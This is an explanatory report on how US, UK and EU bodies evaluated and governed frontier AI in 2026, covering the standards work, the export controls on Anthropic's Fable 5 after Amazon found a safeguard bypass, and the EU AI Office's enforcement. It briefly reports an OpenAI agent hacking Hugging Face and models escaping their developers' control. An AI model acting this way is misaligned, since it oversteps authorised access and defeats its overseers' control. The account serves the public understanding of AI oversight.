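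On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, with a focus on agents. Comments close on 18 December. NIST wants its shared vocabulary to inform later standards. Two laboratories can't compare how often attackers hijacked an agent if one counts every hidden instruction the agent followed and the other counts only those that did damage.

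It is harder to tell whether any of this works. A separate report published by NIST in 2026 outlines a way to judge whether an AI standard achieves goals such as reducing harm and promoting innovation. Standards bodies have been writing AI standards for years, so it is a little surprising that work on evaluating them is still at such an early stage.

### Into government purchasing

American guidance could gain force without a new law if the government used it to decide what to buy. On 18 March 2026 the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. GSA runs USAi, a platform where government employees can try models before their agencies buy them.

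According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the institute will help GSA and other agencies test AI systems' performance, security and functionality in their employees' day-to-day work. The partners will produce guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments" and tools for measuring performance after deployment. "Pre-deployment" here means before an agency starts using a product, which may already have been on sale for months. GSA adds that the institute will help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and the two will write checklists for other agencies.

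A company can't ignore a checklist as easily if a large customer won't buy until the company has answered every question. But neither agency announced a pass mark or told buyers to reject a product that does badly. GSA's stated goal is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Those aims can conflict, and officials who want to speed up purchases may not write a checklist that often blocks them.

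That month, GSA also proposed a compulsory contract clause on safeguarding AI systems, according to *AI for GSA Contractors* by the law firm Jenner & Block. The clause is separate from the memorandum and stronger, and it would apply to suppliers that sell AI to the government or use it in their work for the government. If officials wrote one of the institute's tests into such a clause, a supplier that failed the test could be in breach of contract.

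### The European route through harmonised standards

The AI Act links standards to legal duties. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then get a presumption of conformity, which signing the Code of Practice does not provide.

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the bodies doing this work, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The Commission made the request before lawmakers agreed on the Act's final text, so the committees started work without knowing exactly what their standards had to satisfy. Reaching consensus among companies and national delegations is also slow, as Fort says of standard-setting generally. She adds that some subjects lack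 enough scientific evidence for a standard. For example, a committee can't settle on a test for loss of human control while researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models. The Code fills that gap until a harmonised standard exists. It was much quicker to produce than a standard because appointed experts could decide on the wording without every delegation's agreement. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can also write its own technical rules, called common specifications.

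The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a score should reflect the ability being tested rather than a fault in the test, hold outside the test, and be repeatable by another team. A company looking for practical instructions might well turn to the international network's guidance, which cites this requirement in a footnote. The network's members based much of that guidance on the American AI 800-2. Methods that US staff developed in voluntary tests could therefore help companies comply with European law, even though the same staff have orders to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation.

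### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier.

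By then members had run three joint tests. For the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1. In February 2025 the network tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards held better in some than in others. Automated graders also varied in how well they agreed with human reviewers, so a tester relying on them alone could have mistaken a grading problem for a difference between languages. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on tasks involving private information, fraud and hacking. The organisers cared more about finding problems with the methods than about ranking the models.

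UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The members wrote the document for third-party evaluators, particularly newcomers who run existing tests. Much of the advice is about record-keeping, such as noting which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different servers.

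Their most demanding advice concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A tester who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score rises may only be fitting them to the particular questions in the test. The members therefore recommend dividing the tasks into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the set-up, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run.

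The members don't spell out that this rule makes the final score less precise. If a tester applied it to the US institute's collection of 285 hacking puzzles, it might leave 70 for the final score. For a model that solves 39.3 percent of the puzzles, the standard error would double from 2.9 to 5.8 points. The members do call the percentages a rule of thumb and say that a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning. But most difficult benchmarks are not very large, so a tester may have to choose between a precise score and one free of this bias.

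The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, or the tests that bear most directly on whether a model is dangerous: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, uplift studies and propensity evaluations (which measure how a model tends to behave, not what it can do). The members also warn that automatic grading can push testers towards whatever a machine can easily score. Starting with the easier tests makes sense for new evaluators, and the network plans to give agents particular attention next, but for now its shared methods are most developed for the tests with the lowest stakes.

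### What should institutes tell one another?

At the San Francisco meeting, members promised to share research, domestic evaluation results and technical tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tries to work out what is appropriate for the two institutes closest to the leading companies. She asks whether a piece of information belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone misuse a model or build a more capable one.

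By this test, the institutes should routinely share standards for evaluation, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute, and software such as Inspect. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and results for models already on sale. They should not share results for unreleased models, model access, or company secrets across the network, though a government might share some of these with one trusted ally.

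The institutes have worked in much the same way in practice. The American and British institutes have exchanged results and tested models together before release, while the network as a whole has mostly produced advice on methods. Thurnherr urges caution because companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much, though she notes that this would matter less if the two institutes could compel disclosure. Neither can, but the EU AI Office, another network member, has been able to enforce the law against the same companies since August 2026. An American developer might willingly show a flaw to testers at the Commerce Department but object strongly if those testers sent the details to a regulator in Brussels.

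Secrecy also hurts the institutes themselves. If the British institute finds that a new model can disable a certain kind of safeguard and tells only the US institute, Japanese testers may spend a month rediscovering it. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding material such as weapons-related questions and working jailbreaks. Outsiders could then judge how good a test was without seeing the dangerous details. The French institute asks evaluators to decide first who will use the result, for which decision, and what result would change that decision. Testers who did this could often send a colleague abroad a short answer instead of a sensitive file.

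Software may remove part of the problem. NIST is working with OpenMined, an organisation that develops tools for analysing data without handing it over. In principle, testers could run an evaluation without seeing a company's private data or showing the company their questions. But this protects the inputs better than the conclusions, because a finding that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent is sensitive no matter how the testers obtained it.

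Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes share so much that they all make the same mistakes. This is a real possibility because the American and British institutes already share Inspect, and the network recommends Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot program to new evaluators. If two governments use the same software and benchmark, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fault in either would affect both results.

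### Who should write the standards

Fort thinks AI safety institutes could contribute more to international standards than they do, because they combine technical staff with government authority. She compares three possible groups of countries. The Seoul Declaration in the first row is a 2024 statement on AI by ten governments and the EU.

| Participants | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
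|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The ratings are Fort's judgements rather than measurements. She suggests using several groups at once. The current network resembles her group of Seoul signatories, except that it includes Kenya and has no separate seats for Germany and Italy. It should therefore be suited to agreeing on safety thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a developer must add protection or stop.

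The members haven't published any such thresholds. Before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged them to seek consensus on companies' safety frameworks, which set such thresholds. Their first joint document instead covers how to run a test. Their mandates probably don't allow them to agree on more than that. American and European staff can both accept that a tester should record a model's settings, but if they agreed on a score that marked a model as too dangerous to release, the EU AI Office could use it against an American company.

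No Chinese institute belongs to the network, although most of the evaluations the US institute now publishes are of Chinese models. Fort proposed incident response as a subject on which Washington and Beijing might agree. The American practices of October 2026 cover part of that subject, but they would be an awkward starting point for talks because the National Security Agency is one of their publishers.

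## What happened to the US institute's findings inside government

A standard takes years to write, but testers can also take a result straight to an official who has to make a decision that week. In June 2026 the US government restricted American frontier models for the first time, starting with two from Anthropic, and then asked OpenAI to hold back the release of one of its models. The US institute's staff tested models from both companies, but others made the decisions. The institute's results seem to have mattered, if at all, only when officials were deciding whether to ease limits they had already set.

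### A director who lasted four days

The year's first dispute was over who would lead the institute. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, however, a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

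The reason for Burns's removal is known only from press reports. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post story that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

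The change of director was unrelated to any test result. The director's experience inside two frontier developers seems to have counted against him, even though it would have helped him know better than most what to ask them for.

At about the same time, White House officials gained a say in running the institute. A senior Commerce official later told The Information, according to Reuters, that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two of them to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

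### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of argument among officials about how strict it should be. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model. Trump rejected that draft out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI until March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the period shrank to 30 days.

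The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of reviewing frontier models. It gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary review. In that review, a developer can ask whether its model is above the threshold, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive it early.

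Under the text printed in the Federal Register, officials can review a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Press accounts usually describe the review as lasting up to 30 days before wide release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a few banks on 1 September and to everybody on 1 October. Officials could have it from 2 August, and would then have September to see what the banks found.

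The order does not mention the institute. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, among other officials about the design, but the NSA's director does not have to consult the Secretary when setting the threshold. This makes some sense because the institute's mission is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and the NSA knows things about hacking that it can't share widely. But the institute's agreements with companies already allowed classified testing, and some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

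It was also unclear whether the new group could do that work. The Brennan Center pointed out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury knew about threats to banks but not about AI risks in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order provided no new money. It also warned that important developers might decline to take part, that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

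The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. That assurance covers only that section, and another section leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Those powers include export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story. The Journal's sources linked the pause to a growing fear that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute could keep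 testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The security reason makes sense for some material, since a detailed account of how a model broke into industrial software could help an attacker do the same. It is less convincing for what the institute had been publishing. Every report on a particular company's models since 2024 had been about Chinese models that anyone could download, so the Chinese government did not need NIST's reports to learn what DeepSeek's models could do.

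Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. In the letter, which his office published, he argued that open findings help researchers outside government, and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He did not object to the NSA's new role, and wanted the two agencies to work together.

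The institute has resumed publishing assessments, at least of Chinese models. Its staff finished the first of three new ones, on GLM-5.2, less than two weeks after Budd's letter, and the third, on GLM-5.3, appears on NIST's news page. There is no public evidence that the letter prompted the institute to resume.

The Associated Press went too far when it reported on 8 November, in an article carried by ABC News, that the institute "has stopped publishing its research", although the institute has published no new report devoted to an American model. Officials cannot have banned every figure about American models, because the July report on GLM-5.2 included hacking scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

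### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day the Journal's story appeared. Both products run on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US government testers, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic does not say how many hours each group spent. Transformer wrote that the US institute "seems to have tested the model itself days before it was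 taken offline". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

The warning officials acted on came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Unnamed sources told Axios that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

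At 1 p.m. on Friday, officials told Anthropic it had 90 minutes to take both models down. The company's source said the officials described a national security threat but gave no details. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

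Sacks, who by then held only an advisory role, publicly gave the administration's side. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the controls by taking the report seriously.

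Whether the jailbreak was dangerous depends on what it added to the tools attackers already had. When Anthropic later made this comparison, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

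The institute's staff could have answered this question, probably within a day or two, by running Amazon's requests on other models. None of the published accounts mentions anyone asking them to before Lutnick sent his letter. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

A reassuring result might not have helped. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. If the security agencies had already lost trust in Anthropic because of this, Amazon's report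 may have been mainly an occasion for the government to act on existing concerns.

The legal basis was also new. Lutnick cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep exports away from foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

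### How the restrictions ended

Technical work became more prominent after the models went offline. Senior Anthropic staff arrived in Washington within two days, and Fall held technical meetings with them and with administration officials. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

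On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, from the controls on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the institute's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

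That sentence is the best public evidence that the institute's findings mattered. But it comes from the company, and the institute has not published the results. If it is accurate, the testers thought well of the old safeguards too, which makes the restriction harder to justify on technical grounds.

Officials gave the institute less credit. In a public post quoted by GovConWire, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". When he withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export office. Transformer attributed the reversal to pressure from Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The test results may have given officials a respectable technical reason for a reversal that some of them already wanted.

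### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while the Anthropic controls were still in place, Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices, neither of which is a lead agency under the June order, then asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group at first. The source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

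OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June, when it opened a limited preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

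The institute carried out further tests during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and general release followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

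That was formally correct. But less than four weeks earlier, a rival had lost its two best products in a single day, so OpenAI had good reason to wait for officials' approval whether or not any law required it. One person familiar with the Anthropic case had already called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

The institute did finish testing GPT-5.6 before the wider release, but it is unclear whether the tests affected that release. No account describes what the testers found or any change that OpenAI made as a result. The company had planned from the start to release the model widely within weeks, and it did so after 13 days. The tests may have removed officials' doubts, or officials may have become ready to agree for other reasons while the testing went on. Transformer judged that the institute was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval.

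### An unpublished framework and another resignation

Fall resigned in July after about three months as director, according to two unnamed sources who spoke to the Daily Signal (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). A Commerce spokesperson confirmed on the record that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting director. Neither the sources nor the spokesperson gave a reason for Fall's departure. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) describes Fall holding technical meetings in Washington in June while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit. That is a normal division of work between a technical director and a minister, but it also shows how far the institute's head was from the decision. In November the institute still had no permanent director.

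The agencies' voluntary review framework was due on 1 August, and the White House announced on 3 August that it was final. The White House did not release the document, the measures that testers would use, or the date when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Keeping the hacking tests secret is defensible, since a developer could otherwise train its model to do well or badly on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. A company needs to know who will test its model, how long the testing will take and what happens if the testers find something. The participating companies presumably know this, but because the procedure is secret, a smaller developer or a member of Congress cannot check whether officials treat everyone alike. Reuters reported in October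 that the institute plays a role in the framework, but did not specify the role.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI, according to Reuters. The report did not name the three officials.

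The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that the institute's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two news reports suggest that the reporting lines have probably changed in some way, but no official document confirms this, and it is unclear whether anyone has physically moved.

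People who favour the change told the Associated Press that it could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support them to some extent. The people with real influence then were in the White House and the Treasury, and a tester with regular access to them might have pointed out on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5. The institute's officials would now report to the same two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so findings would pass through fewer people.

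Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry or the president's politics. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such jobs. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but the White House has reportedly removed a director because of his former employer, and Cairncross helped to stop the institute's reports. Anthropic's quarrel with the administration also gives testers reason to wonder how their bosses would receive a favourable result about the company's models.

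Regular publication would do much to settle the argument, because outsiders could compare the institute's results with officials' decisions. If its reports on American models stay private, outsiders won't be able to tell whether officials rejected a finding for good reasons or suppressed it.

The institute must also compete with more bodies for attention. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In October he made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country's lead in AI.

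### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, the day Trump ordered agencies to adopt the term "Super Intelligence", he and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check on them, according to ABC News.

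On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against except each company's own rules.

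The accord covers Meta and Nvidia, which have no announced testing agreement with the institute. But its auditors will check whether a company follows its procedures rather than try to break its model, so a company with weak procedures could pass with a dangerous model. Companies will also hire their own auditors, an arrangement the Federation of American Scientists objects to. The institute could help by supplying tests that every auditor had to use, and its published guidance on evaluation would be a good starting point.

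### Bills that would put the institute into law

The administration was able to do everything it did to the institute in 2026 because no act of Congress defines the institute's job. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked through in late June, would write the institute's present tasks into law and modestly raise its funding. It would also order a study of whether the institute needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST, either for another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within the department. Two people familiar with the committee's talks told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving the institute to the Energy, State or War Department, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

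A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would take the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, with a much larger budget. The institute would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override some state laws. Most Democrats thought that part too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the present Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass pieces of it separately.

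As Transformer describes them, neither bill would require a Commerce Secretary to wait for the institute's results before restricting a model, or to explain why he had ignored them. If the AI Security and Innovation Act had been law in June, Lutnick could still have sent the same letter when he did.

Three later proposals, none of which has become law, would give the government much stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow officials to block dangerous models.

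- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Under any of these, a test result could become the stated basis for a legal decision. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it shut down Fable 5, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". A company could then challenge the evidence as well as the decision, and the testers would have to defend their methods to people with a strong interest in proving them wrong.

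## How the EU AI Office gathers evidence and enforces the law

European law already allows officials to base a legal decision on a test result, as the proposed American bills would. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has had the power to demand information from companies, test their models and order changes, and the Commission can fine companies that don't comply. By early December, the Office had demanded information more than once but had not announced any use of the other powers.

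### Where the evidence comes from

Companies supply most of the office's evidence. Those that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice send a report before each release, and the others must show in another way that they have evaluated their models and reduced the risks. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code gives signatories five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

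A company that writes its own report can leave things out or fail to notice them. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories want the EU to be able to check such claims, such as how much computation a company used or how its model did in tests.

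When enforcement began, the AI Office opened a secure tool for whistleblowers, which the Code's chairs had asked for a year earlier. It also opened a complaints tool and a channel for firms that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those firms may be the first outsiders to notice when an update makes a model behave worse, but they depend on the provider they would be reporting.

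Staff then have to judge whether a company's answers make sense. In June, about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Their lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems. He advises on testing and evaluating models, and on innovation and adoption.

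### Sixty outside experts

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Most are academics, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. No country may have more than three members.

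The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, which matter because so few people know how to test frontier models. One member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI, a research group under contract to the office. The Commission's list of members, last updated in November, also includes Abate, who now advises the office. The list may be out of date. If it isn't, one of the independent experts who are supposed to warn the office also advises it.

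The panel's main formal power is to send the office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning. Members can do this if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists alerts alongside the panel's advice on classifying and evaluating models. An alert lets the office investigate a model's risks without first finding that the company's documents are inadequate.

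The Commission has not mentioned any alert in its accounts of the panel's meetings. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. Members also discussed whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. By then the main incidents had been public for more than two months. To give earlier warning, members would need to know about models still in development, but companies send their reports to the office, not to the panel.

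The scientific panel's members first met in person on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they were still working out the scope of their first projects, which concern evaluations and risks such as hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The office's staff and contractors will therefore probably do most of the technical work behind its first decisions.

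### Testers under contract

In 2025 the office offered contracts worth €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* explains that five of the six contracts, or "lots", each cover one type of systemic risk. The sixth is for evaluation software. A forum post encouraging safety researchers to apply, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the sums for four of them:

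| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattacks | €2.0 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |

That leaves about €2.3 million for the software and for the fifth type of risk, which the office calls "sociotechnical".

FAR.AI leads the group that won the first lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will give the office descriptions of how an attacker might use a model, benchmarks based on those scenarios, and assessments of frontier models. Its partners include SaferAI and GovAI, as well as SecureBio, which will develop the biological tests. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar work from the US institute (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a supplier should make it easier for the EU and the US to compare results, but anything SecureBio overlooks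 could be missing from both sets of tests.

The contractors can write tests without a company's help. To run them on an unreleased model, or on a released one with its safeguards off, they need the company to agree or the office to order access.

### How ENISA obtained Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the office. Its long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows how slow the process can be when it depends on a foreign company's consent.

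After months of requests from EU officials, Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to give them access to its Mythos model, according to The Next Web. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations that month, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait longer. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received access and was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews put the delay at three months in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

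The US export controls on Mythos 5 in June may have caused part of the delay, but not all of it, because ENISA only got access ten weeks after they ended. The EU AI Office's new legal powers don't seem to have secured that access, since Regnier attributed it to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

Europe has its own developers, including Mistral, the best known, but the models that worried officials most in 2026 were American. The Commerce Department can offer an American company help from government specialists and can also restrict its exports. The EU's main advantage is its market. The AI Act covers a foreign company that places a model on that market, but if the company gives the model only to a few partners elsewhere, European officials have much weaker legal grounds for demanding access to it. Companies are most likely to limit a release like this when they think a model is dangerous.

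British testers also deal mainly with American-owned companies and have no legal power over them, yet they were trying to break the safeguards on Anthropic's model in the weeks before its launch. A home industry therefore can't fully explain early access. The testers' experience and the trust they have built since 2023 may matter more than the companies' nationality. If so, the EU AI Office could earn earlier access by finding flaws that companies want to know about.

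ENISA was still working on Mythos 5 under a voluntary arrangement in September, not carrying out an evaluation ordered under the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament in June that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". Regnier did not explain what ENISA was testing for or whether the EU AI Office would receive the results.

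### From a question to a recall

The Act gives the Commission three powers to investigate and correct a provider's conduct, and the office exercises them on its behalf. The first, under Article 91, is to demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its work. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who can receive these requests.

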